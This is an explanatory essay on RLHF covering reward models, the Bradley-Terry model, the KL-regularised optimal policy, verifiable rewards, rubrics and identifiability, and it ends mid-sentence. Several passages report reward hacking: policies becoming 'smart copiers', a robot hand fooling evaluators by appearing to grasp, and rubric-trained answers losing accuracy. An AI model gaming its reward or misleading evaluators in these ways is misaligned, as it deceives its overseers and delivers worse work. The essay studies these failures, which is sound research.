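# Reward learning and policy optimisation as separate problems in RLHF

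## Policies, rewards and the two training stages

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs, usually with two models. The reward model learns to predict which outputs people prefer. The policy, which is the system people will eventually use, then learns to produce outputs that score highly on the reward model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players this way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to train InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3,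 which was more than a hundred times larger but had no such training.

### Policy, reward, return and regret

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates the vocabulary of reinforcement learning with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. Every minute, the thermostat reads the temperature (the state) and switches the heater on or off (the action). Its policy is the rule for choosing the action from the state. More precisely, a policy assigns a probability to each action in each state, so "on whenever the room is below 70°F" is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1.

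The reward is a number that scores each step. For a thermostat, it might be 1 for each minute the room is within a degree of 70°F and 0 for every other minute. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, often with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Without a discount, a thermostat that keeps the room in range for 1,100 minutes of a day has a return of 1,100. A policy's regret is the amount by which its return falls short of the best possible return. If the room starts cold and the best possible return is 1,400, this thermostat's regret is 300. In symbols, J(π) is the average return of a policy π, J* is the highest average return of any policy, and the regret is J* − J(π).

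A language model fits the same scheme in a simpler form. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the model receives one score at the end. The thermostat's action affects the next temperature, but in the standard set-up an answer doesn't affect the next prompt, so the return is just the reward for a single answer. The training environment of Ouyang and colleagues presented a random customer prompt, took a response, returned a reward and ended the episode. Theorists call this a contextual bandit, after the slot machine, where one pull brings one payout.

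Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so one can also treat each token as an action and each unfinished text as a state. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that this is unnecessary when only the complete answer receives a score. In their experiments, treating the whole answer as a single action did not reduce performance. Conversations and tasks that run over many steps may still need to be modelled as a sequence of states and actions.

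### From comparisons to a reward model

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the environment returns a numerical reward after each action. This reward is easy to supply for a thermostat, because a thermometer measures what the owner cares about. No instrument measures how good an answer is, so RLHF starts by having people pick the better of two outputs. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and the contractors typically took three to five seconds to choose. For language models, people compare two or more answers to the same prompt.

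Getting numbers out of choices takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Suppose that behind the choices there is a function r*, which gives each answer y to a prompt x a reward r*(x, y). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

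The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. A difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or a 73% chance that the person prefers the answer with the higher reward, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Chess ratings work on the same principle, as Christiano and colleagues note, and a difference of 1 in reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer would not change the predictions.

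This is an assumption about people, and researchers sometimes modify it. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they occasionally make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. With this change, a reward difference of 1 gives a 71% chance that the person picks the option with the higher reward, and the chance never exceeds 95%, however large the difference.

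Reward learning runs the formula backwards, from choices to rewards. Nobody knows r*. What developers have is a dataset D of comparisons, each with a prompt x, the answer y⁺ that a person chose and the answer y⁻ that the person rejected. They take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to make this loss small:

L(r̂) = −E_D[log σ(r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻))].

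Here r̂ is the reward model, and E_D means the average over the dataset. The σ term is the probability of the person's actual choice if r̂ were the true reward. The minus sign turns a high probability into a small loss. A comparison's loss is 0.31 when r̂ scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores it 1 point below. Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that, for a reward model that is linear in its features, this amounts to logistic regression on the difference between two answers. Ouyang and colleagues collected more comparisons per prompt by asking labellers to rank four to nine answers at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

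### From the reward model to a policy

Policy optimisation takes r̂ as fixed and changes the policy. It looks for the π that maximises

E[r̂(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average reward-model score of the policy's own answers to prompts from a dataset. In the second term, π₀ is the reference policy, normally the model at the start of this stage, already trained to imitate human-written examples. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the policy's own answers, where π(y|x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x. It is zero when the two policies agree and large when π often generates answers that π₀ would almost never generate. The weight β sets the size of the penalty for a given divergence, so a small β lets the policy move far from π₀.

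Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the KL penalty, the best policy would give the single highest-scoring answer every time, even if the reward model captured people's preferences perfectly. Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their experiments on style, the penalty was also part of the task, because people judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

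The objective has an exact solution:

π_β(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r̂(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The optimal policy is found by multiplying the reference policy's probability for each answer by exp(r̂/β), then dividing by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a prompt with only three possible answers, the optimum depends on β as follows.

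| Answer | Score r̂ | Reference policy | Optimum at β = 2 | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20% | 33% | 47% | 73% |
| B | 1 | 50% | 49% | 43% | 25% |
| C | 0 | 30% | 18% | 10% | 2% |

At β = 1, a policy that always wrote A would score 2, but its penalty would be log 5, or 1.61, which leaves 0.39. The mixture in the table scores 1.38 on average with a penalty of 0.23, which leaves 1.14, the highest value any policy can reach.

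The proof takes a few lines, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) sets it out. Taking logarithms of the solution gives r̂ = β log(π_β / π₀) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective for one prompt turns it into

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_β).

The first term does not depend on π. The second subtracts a divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_β, so π_β is the unique best policy. Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists derived it in the 2000s. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

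Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, in which the reference policy is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. This makes it easy to see that the reward only reweights answers the reference policy could already produce, so an answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

Real prompts have too many possible answers for anyone to compute Z(x). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a rearrangement in which Z(x) cancels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this rearrangement to train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Two-stage RLHF instead approximates the optimum, π_β, by repeating three steps: the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes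 the higher-scoring answers somewhat more probable.

### Three things called "reward"

Papers on RLHF use the word "reward" loosely, and much of the argument about the method turns on what it refers to. The intended reward, r*, is the function that would score outputs exactly as the people giving feedback would want them scored. It is hypothetical, and it appears in no dataset. The feedback is the record of choices that people actually made. The reward model, r̂, is a network fitted to that record. (PPO in practice maximises yet another quantity, the reward model's score minus the KL penalty, and Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, call that "the full reward".)

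The summarisation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues show how labellers' choices can differ from what they want. The labellers were told to penalise inaccuracy, so accuracy was at least part of what they wanted. But the researchers suspected that some labellers checked quickly by looking for sentences copied from the original. Choices made that way favour copying, and a reward model fitted to them will score copying highly. The trained policies did become "smart copiers", which mostly lifted whole sentences from the text. Labellers liked the results, but Ziegler and colleagues warn that a high rating from the same labellers shows only that the training fitted their judgements, not that those judgements captured what mattered.

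Even honest and careful feedback is a noisy trace of r*. The labellers of Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. (The match with the 73% above is an accident. Two people who each prefer the same answer with probability 0.73, independently, would agree only 61% of the time.)

Regret is calculated from r*, but training uses only r̂. In the three-answer example with β = 1, if the reward model is exactly right, optimisation lowers the regret from 1.10 to 0.62. The remaining regret is due to the KL penalty, which keeps the policy from always writing A, the best answer. If the reward model were the same but the intended rewards were 0 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, training would produce the same scores and the same final policy, but the regret would rise from 0.70 to 1.04.

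### One pass or many

Reward model training can finish before policy training begins, or the two stages can interleave. In what Ziegler and colleagues call the offline case, people compare only answers from the original language model, and the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains. In their online case, people keep comparing new answers from the changing policy, and the researchers retrain the reward model 19 times after its first training, starting over each time with all the labels collected so far.

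Other schedules are common. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between sending large batches of comparisons to labellers and retraining their models. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updated the reward model and the policy roughly once a week and gave each new policy to the people supplying the comparisons. Christiano and colleagues updated both networks continuously, side by side, in their robot and Atari experiments. All of these count as two-stage RLHF because, whatever the schedule, the comparisons train the reward model on its own loss and the policy learns from the reward model's scores. Lambert describes the leading models of 2026 as products of many such rounds, mixed with other kinds of training.

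## Why the reward must be inferred

Policy optimisation needs a score for every answer the policy writes, and RLHF gets those scores from a model fitted to people's judgements. The argument for inferring the reward this way has four premises. The environment doesn't provide the intended reward. Users know what they want only implicitly and can't write it as a formula. People can judge only a small share of the outputs that training needs scored. And each judgement is evidence about the goal rather than the goal itself.

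### The four premises and their objections

An Atari game displays a score, but most tasks that people care about do not. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) gives examples from ordering food to running a business, where the objective is available only through the user's intentions. For some tasks, people can build a substitute for the score, such as tests that check a program or an answer key that checks a sum. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that training on such checks now underpins most open reasoning models. This training doesn't need human comparisons, but somebody still chose the tests or wrote the answer key to stand in for a goal, and the reward measures only what those checks cover.

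Writing the reward as a formula is hard. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot scrambling an egg. The formula would have to use the robot's sensor readings, and nobody knows how to compute from them whether an egg is properly scrambled. A rough formula often produces behaviour that satisfies it but isn't what its author wanted. Even in simulated tasks with expert-written rewards, human judgement sometimes worked better. The reward for a walking robot called Ant included a bonus for staying upright. The researchers also asked people to prefer clips of the robot standing upright, and it did better with their comparisons than with comparisons generated from the formula.

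Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that a neural network can learn what users want from them, even when users can't state it. In support, they note that nobody can write a formula that tells cats from dogs in photographs, yet networks learn to do it from labelled examples. This analogy shows that a network can learn a goal that nobody can state. It gives less reason to think the labels will be good enough, because people rarely disagree about which photographs show cats but often disagree about which advice is good. The research programme also assumes that judging an outcome is usually easier than producing it.

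Having people judge every answer during training would be slow and expensive. Suppose a training run has 250 updates and each uses 4,000 fresh answers. At one minute per answer, people would need about 16,700 hours to judge all million answers, or more than eight years of full-time work for one person. At the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, this would cost about $121,000. A second run with a different setting would cost as much again, because the policy would write different answers. Collecting 50,000 comparisons at two minutes each would take about 1,700 hours, and a reward model fitted to them could score every answer in both runs. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, estimate, though, that a person making comparisons supplies only a few hundred bits of information an hour.

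The reward must still be inferred even when a language model grades a million answers in place of people. Automatic grading removes most of the labour, but the grader's output is a prediction of what people would want, and that prediction may be inaccurate.

The goal has to be inferred from people's judgements wherever they would judge differently if they knew more. When the task is picking the funnier of two jokes, a user's choice may itself be the goal, with nothing behind it to infer. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes a simulated robot hand that researchers trained to grasp an object, using feedback from people who saw only flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, and people rewarded this because it looked the same as reaching for the object, although they wanted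 a grasp. The paper also cites an experiment in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries written by a model.

A training method therefore has to use people's judgements of some outputs to infer how they would judge the many they never saw. It also has to infer what people wanted, given what they chose. Training a separate reward model is one way to make these inferences. DPO and similar methods have to make them too, but store the result in the policy.

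### The founding demonstration

Before 2017, researchers had learned rewards from human feedback only for problems much simpler than those deep reinforcement learning could handle. Christiano and colleagues took eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games that already had rewards, hid those rewards from the learner, and used them only to measure the results.

Contractors read one or two sentences about a task before comparing any clips. The researchers used 700 human comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The researchers also removed a hidden clue from the standard robot tasks, in which a run ends when the robot falls over. An agent could learn from this alone that falling is bad.

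On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the real reward. The researchers also had a program make comparisons, always choosing the clip with the higher real reward. With 1,400 of these, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the real reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward made learning easier by giving credit for behaviour that usually comes before success. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on the Ant task, where they were better.

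Atari games were harder. Agents trained on generated comparisons matched or came close to score-trained agents on Pong and BeamRider, but never on Breakout or Space Invaders. Human comparisons often did about as well as 40% fewer generated ones. In Q*bert, where short clips can be confusing, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level. In the driving game Enduro, however, the agent trained on human feedback beat one trained the same way on the game's score. An agent that explores at random seldom overtakes another car, so it seldom learns anything from the score, whereas people tended to reward any progress towards overtaking.

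These results support the claim that a few hours of human judgement can replace a reward that the learner can't see. They are less conclusive about how reliably this happens, because each curve for human feedback comes from a single run and one of the researchers supplied the feedback for two of the robot tasks. The researchers also dropped the penalty for large torques from the robot tasks' rewards, because people can't see torque in a video. This made the comparison fair, but it also removed a part of the reward that judgements of video clips could hardly have recovered.

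The method is mainly useful for goals that have no reward function. With 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, the researchers taught a one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright each time. They gave the feedback themselves and could judge the result only by eye. Human time was also no longer the overwhelming expense. A day of computing for an Atari run cost about $25, and the researchers estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

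### Rewards that seem to be observed

A game score is the clearest example of an observed reward. If the goal is a high score, the reward doesn't have to be inferred, but the score is no longer the right reward when the goal is something else. Christiano and colleagues used roughly 1,300 comparisons to train an Enduro agent to drive level with the other cars instead of overtaking them, a goal for which the game's usual score was of no use.

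Unit tests and answer checkers come next. Training on them goes by the name of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it uses no reward model fitted to human preferences. Gupta and Joshi, who survey 58 studies of it, still distinguish the reward r* that the designer intends from the reward r̃ that the checker emits. Suppose both are 0 or 1. If the checker wrongly accepts a fraction ρ⁺ of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects a fraction ρ⁻ of correct ones, the average emitted reward is

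E[r̃ | r*] = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r*.

One study in the survey measured how often checkers wrongly rejected or accepted answers to a set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones, so correct answers received an average reward of 0.90 and incorrect ones received 0. A language model checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones, so the averages were 0.84 and 0.34. This reduced the difference that training can learn from, from 0.90 to 0.50.

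Unit tests check a program's output on only some inputs, so whether it works on the others has to be inferred. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that passing the public tests is necessary but not sufficient for correctness, so a failure is much more reliable evidence than a pass. Even formal proofs have a version of this gap. A proof checker such as Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement expresses the problem they had in mind.

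The gap's practical importance is less clear. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a small coding model on 250 tasks, one with rewards based on the original tests, about three per task, and the other with rewards based on about a hundred additional tests per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, and nearly half of the passes that the additional tests would have rejected were programs with real bugs. Yet the two versions' scores on new tasks differed by only 0.20 points. Treating the weak tests as the true reward did little harm for these models, which had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained for 400 steps. Gupta and Joshi find much worse outcomes when the policy can learn to trigger a checker's mistakes, so Zhang's result is reassuring only about a particular kind of checker error.

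Checkers also cover only part of what people ask for. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) note that developers usually need a specific reward function for each benchmark, and that correctness checks don't extend naturally to long proofs or open-ended writing. They tried using the log-probability that the policy gives to a reference answer after its own reasoning as the reward, which requires only the reference answer. On long answers, this did about as well as ordinary training to imitate the reference. The method uses closeness to one good answer as a proxy for quality.

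A thumbs-up seems more direct because it comes from the person whose goal matters, but most users press nothing. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write the observed signal as a product, Y = Y* · T, where Y* is 1 if the user is satisfied and T is 1 if the user is inclined to respond. The system records a like, a share or a copied answer only when both are 1. The invented figures below show how this can mislead.

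| | Factual questions | Open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Users who are satisfied | 60% | 80% |
| Satisfied users who copy the answer | 50% | 5% |
| Answers copied | 30% | 4% |
| Satisfied users among those who did not copy | 43% | 79% |

A reward model that treats every uncopied answer as a failure would rate the factual answers far above the conversation, although users liked the conversation more. Wang and colleagues correct for this by estimating users' satisfaction and their inclination to respond separately. They prove that the correction removes the bias if the estimated probabilities are right. This condition is hard to meet because a 30% copy rate could mean that 60% of users were satisfied and half of them copied the answer, or that 30% were satisfied and all of them copied it. Their experiments simulated missing responses in datasets that already had labels, so they could check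 their estimates against those labels, which a company with only its usage logs couldn't do.

If a person rated every action, the agent would never go without feedback. In TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a trainer watches the agent and gives each action a number. Knox and Stone (2008) used this method to teach an agent Tetris, and by its third game it was clearing more than 50 lines on average. The agent still had to infer how the trainer would rate each possible action, so it fitted a model of the trainer's ratings and chose the action with the highest predicted rating.

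The meaning of such a rating is also uncertain. Leike and colleagues class the ratings in TAMER as feedback on value, meaning how good an action is once its later consequences count. They class those in COACH (MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) as feedback on advantage, meaning how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. A trainer who praises a dog for sitting, then stops praising it once it always sits, is giving advantage feedback. An algorithm that treated the later silence as a low value would wrongly start to score sitting as a bad action. Both kinds of rating also require the trainer to know which actions lead to good results, whereas someone comparing outcomes only needs to recognise good results. Christiano and colleagues report that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores.

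The most recent alternative is a written rubric. For each prompt, a rubric lists criteria with weights, and a language model decides which criteria an answer meets. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026) the reward is the weighted share of criteria met,

R(x, y) = Σ wₖ sₖ(x, y) / Σ wₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and sₖ is 1 if the judge finds it satisfied and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric for a question about headaches gives 5 points for naming the warning signs, 3 for advice on when to see a doctor and 2 for mentioning a suitable painkiller. An answer that meets the first two criteria scores 0.8. An answer that meets all three scores 1, even if it also contains a dangerous falsehood that the rubric's author didn't think to forbid.

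Rubric-based training uses a judge's verdicts on a set of criteria. That the verdicts are correct and that the criteria add up to a good answer must both be inferred. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) tested these two assumptions separately on medical and scientific questions. To test the verdicts, it measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that three stronger language models all rejected. With a weak judge on medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge it stayed between 15% and 21%.

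Using a better judge did not fix the rubric's flaws. In the medical run with the strong judge, the stronger models preferred the trained policy's answer to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they followed the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged without it. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, which are easy to list, and less than 9% to errors and other faults. These results come from one training run per setting, and the stronger models' judgements are also a proxy for true quality. *Rubric Dropout*, which also uses a stronger judge for comparison, calls that judge's score the "best available estimate of true quality".

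### Learning from demonstrations instead

People can reveal a goal by pursuing it as well as by judging someone else's attempts. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) define the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, and they characterise all the rewards under which a given policy would be optimal. There are always many such rewards, including one that is zero everywhere, because it makes every policy equally good. Comparisons also leave the reward ambiguous, and some of that ambiguity would remain even with unlimited data.

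*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as an example. A driver weighs speed against safety and comfort but would struggle to write down the weights. If the driver brakes early at an amber light, inverse reinforcement learning looks for weights that make early braking at least as good as everything else the driver could have done. If a person instead watches two rides on a screen and prefers the one with early braking, we can conclude only that they thought it better than that one alternative. A demonstration can therefore carry more information, but only if we assume that the driver drives well, whereas even someone who can't drive can compare two rides.

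In *Reward Modeling*, Lambert describes inverse reinforcement learning and reward modelling in RLHF as the same problem at a high level, but with methods so different that researchers often treat them as separate fields. Demonstrations and comparisons also combine well. Ibarz and colleagues started Atari agents on human demonstrations and then trained them with comparisons, which typically halved the human time needed to reach a given performance. In Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long exploration, agents trained with comparisons alone made no progress because their random play showed people no behaviour worth preferring. In Enduro, the demonstrations hurt performance because the demonstrator played poorly. Some experiments also turned demonstrations into comparisons automatically by recording the human's clip as preferred to the agent's.

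### Whether there is a single reward to infer

All of this assumes that an intended reward exists. A reward gives each answer one number, so it puts all answers in order. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of numbers can reproduce this, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, when 67% of the group actually prefer the majority's choice. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle. One person's choices can also form a cycle, for example when different qualities stand out in different pairs.

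Disagreement between people causes trouble even when preferences don't form a cycle. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% in three well-known RLHF projects, and argue that a single reward model treats the disagreement as noise when some of it reflects real differences in what people want. Suppose 60% of people strongly prefer a short answer and 40% strongly prefer a long one. The Bradley-Terry model fits a reward difference of log(60/40), or 0.41, as if everyone slightly preferred the short answer. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that writes each answer equally often, the optimal policy writes the short answer 98% of the time.

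One response is to model preferences directly instead of scoring each answer with a single number. The developer fits a function that takes two answers and returns the probability that a person prefers the first. These probabilities need not follow from a ranking. The developer then looks for a policy whose answers win at least half of their comparisons against any other policy's, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. In the cycle of A, B and C, that policy gives each answer a third of the time. The developer still has to estimate the function from a limited sample of judgements, so the same two gaps remain.

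This reply works better for cycles than for disagreement. The short answer beats the long one in 60% of comparisons, so the policy that no rival can beat always writes the short answer, and the 40% of people who prefer the long one never get it. Serving both groups requires information about who is asking. Casper and colleagues point to methods that model evaluators individually or tune a model to each user.

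## What comparisons reveal about the reward

Suppose people compared every possible pair of answers any number of times. The reward is identifiable from comparisons if only one reward function could have produced their choices. If several could have, the reward is only partially identifiable, and more comparisons will never separate them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) sorts reward functions into groups whose members would all produce the same data. A learning method that fits the data perfectly can still end up with any member of the group containing the true reward, which is a problem only if the members lead to different policies.

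### Shift and scale

The table gives three reward functions for five answers to two prompts.

| Prompt | Answer | Original | Shifted | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| 1 | B | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| 1 | C | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | D | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | E | 0 | −3 | 0 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the original rewards give A a 73% chance of beating B and an 88% chance of beating C, and they give D a 73% chance of beating E. The shifted rewards, which add 10 to every answer to the first prompt and subtract 3 from every answer to the second, give the same percentages. The shift changes only the reward differences between answers to different prompts. A scores 1 point more than D originally and 14 points more after the shift, but labellers never compare A with D.

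The predicted probability that one answer beats another is σ(k · difference), where the difference is between their rewards and a larger k means people choose more consistently. With k = 1, the doubled rewards give an 88% chance that A beats B. With k = ½, they give the same probabilities for every pair as the original rewards with k = 1. Developers normally set k to 1, which fixes the scale by convention, so one unit of reward is the difference at which people pick the better answer 73% of the time.

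As Skalse and colleagues point out, error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the outcomes. Someone who never made mistakes would choose A over B and B over C every time, whether the rewards were 2, 1 and 0 or 100, 1 and 0. When people do make mistakes, how often they make them also reveals the size of the differences in reward, provided that the noise in their choices has the assumed form.

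The size of the differences in reward matters when outcomes depend on chance. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. Error-free comparisons of the outcomes are the same in both cases, because the prize always ranks first, the safe outcome second and the loss last. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would mistakenly prefer the safe outcome to the prize about 12 times in 100,000 if the prize were 9 and about 2 times in 100,000 if it were 11. Telling these rates apart directly would take tens of thousands of comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun give the general rule that the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability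 of the choice, so near-certain choices add very little.

Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't affect policy optimisation, because in the formula for the optimal policy it multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels. The policy only chooses between answers to the same prompt, so how A compares with D doesn't matter. But a developer who used the scores to pick the best answers across many prompts would be relying on these arbitrary constants.

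A wrong reward scale has the same effect as a wrong β, because the optimal policy depends only on r̂/β. Doubling the rewards, for example, is equivalent to halving β. In the earlier three-answer example, doubling them would raise the best answer's probability at β = 1 from 47% to 73%. A developer who tunes β by looking at the resulting policy will correct the scale error without noticing it.

Tuning β can't correct the reward's scale if the scale varies between topics, because the same β applies to all of them. Liu, Shi and Sun note that the same person may judge some kinds of prompt much more reliably than others. Suppose better spelling and better medical advice are equally valuable, but labellers recognise the better spelling 88% of the time and the better advice only 60% of the time. The reward model will score the improvements at 2 and 0.41 points respectively. With β = 0.5 and a reference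 policy that writes good and bad versions equally often, the optimal policy gets the spelling right 98% of the time and the medical advice right 69% of the time.

### Rewards for single steps

When a task takes many steps, people compare stretches of behaviour, and the reward model has to divide the credit among the steps. For example, a robot might walk into a corridor and then either deliver a parcel or drop it.

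| | One reward | Another reward |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the corridor | 0 | 6 |
| Delivering the parcel | 10 | 4 |
| Dropping the parcel | 0 | −6 |
| Whole run with a delivery | 10 | 10 |
| Whole run with a dropped parcel | 0 | 0 |

Both rewards give the same totals, so comparisons of whole runs can't distinguish them. They differ by potential shaping, which assigns each state a number Φ and adds Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. Here Φ is 6 in the corridor and 0 elsewhere, so a run gains 6 on entering the corridor and loses 6 on leaving. With a discount γ, the added term is γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

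Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons of whole runs determine the reward up to exactly two kinds of change. One is potential shaping in which Φ is the same for all starting states, and the other is any change to the reward for steps that can never occur. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, restate this in terms of returns: the comparisons determine the return of every possible run up to a single constant. This is because the logistic function is invertible, so the probability that one run beats another gives the exact difference between their returns. A policy's average return depends only on the returns of the runs it produces, so the comparisons determine which policies are best, even though the reward for each step remains ambiguous.

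Comparing only clips of equal length reveals less about the reward. In a task described by Knox and colleagues, an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. If a reward model adds 2 to every step, both clips in a comparison gain the same amount, so the predicted choices don't change. But each step now earns 1 point, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Comparing whole runs of different lengths would expose the error. Giving every run the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did, makes the error harmless. The problem also doesn't arise when a chatbot receives one score for one answer.

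Step-level ambiguity can also matter if developers reuse the reward in a new environment. Potential shaping is still harmless there if the discount stays the same, because it never changes which policies are optimal. But steps that were impossible in training can be dangerous, because comparisons put no limit on their reward. For example, if the robot trained on a single floor and later works in a house with a staircase, as it may, the reward for a step down the stairs could have any value.

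A reward learned from demonstrations can be wrong in more ways than one learned from comparisons. Suppose a robot's action leads to the kitchen half the time and to the garden half the time. An expert's choice of action depends only on the average reward, so rewards of 10 for the kitchen and 0 for the garden explain the expert's behaviour as well as 0 and 10, since both average 5. In a new building where the action leads to the kitchen 90% of the time, the first pair averages 9 and the second averages 1. Skalse and colleagues show that a reward learned from demonstrations could imply any value for an action whose consequences have changed. Comparisons of runs avoid this problem because people see which room the robot reached.

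### Values that evaluators sometimes miss

These results assume that people choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes. If they don't, the learned reward can rank the options wrongly even with unlimited data.

In an example from Casper and colleagues, evaluators always judge option A to be worth 1. They judge option B to be worth 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the other 60%, when they overlook its value. If they always choose what looks better to them, A wins 60% of comparisons, and its fitted reward is 0.41 higher than B's. Yet even if B really is worth 0 in that 60% of cases, it is worth 4 on average, so a policy that always chooses A has a regret of 3. Comparisons record how often B wins but not by how much, so they favour options with a high median value over options with a high average.

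The reward model prefers the wrong option in this example only if people's choices contain little noise. Under the Bradley-Terry model with k = 1, the 60% of people who judge A to be 1 point better still pick B 27% of the time, while the 40% who judge B to be 9 points better almost never pick A. A then wins only 44% of comparisons, and the reward model correctly prefers B. A would win a majority only if the people who favour it chose it more than 83% of the time. Even when the reward model ranks the options correctly at k = 1, it fits a difference of 0.25, whereas the true average difference is 3.

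### Judging by regret

The standard method for multi-step tasks assumes that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues argue that people look at how good the decisions were. They describe two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum, because only the second has lost any points so far, but most people would probably prefer the second.

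In their alternative model, the probability of a choice depends on the difference in regret between the clips. When actions have predictable effects, the regret of a clip is

V*(start) − (sum of rewards + V*(end)),

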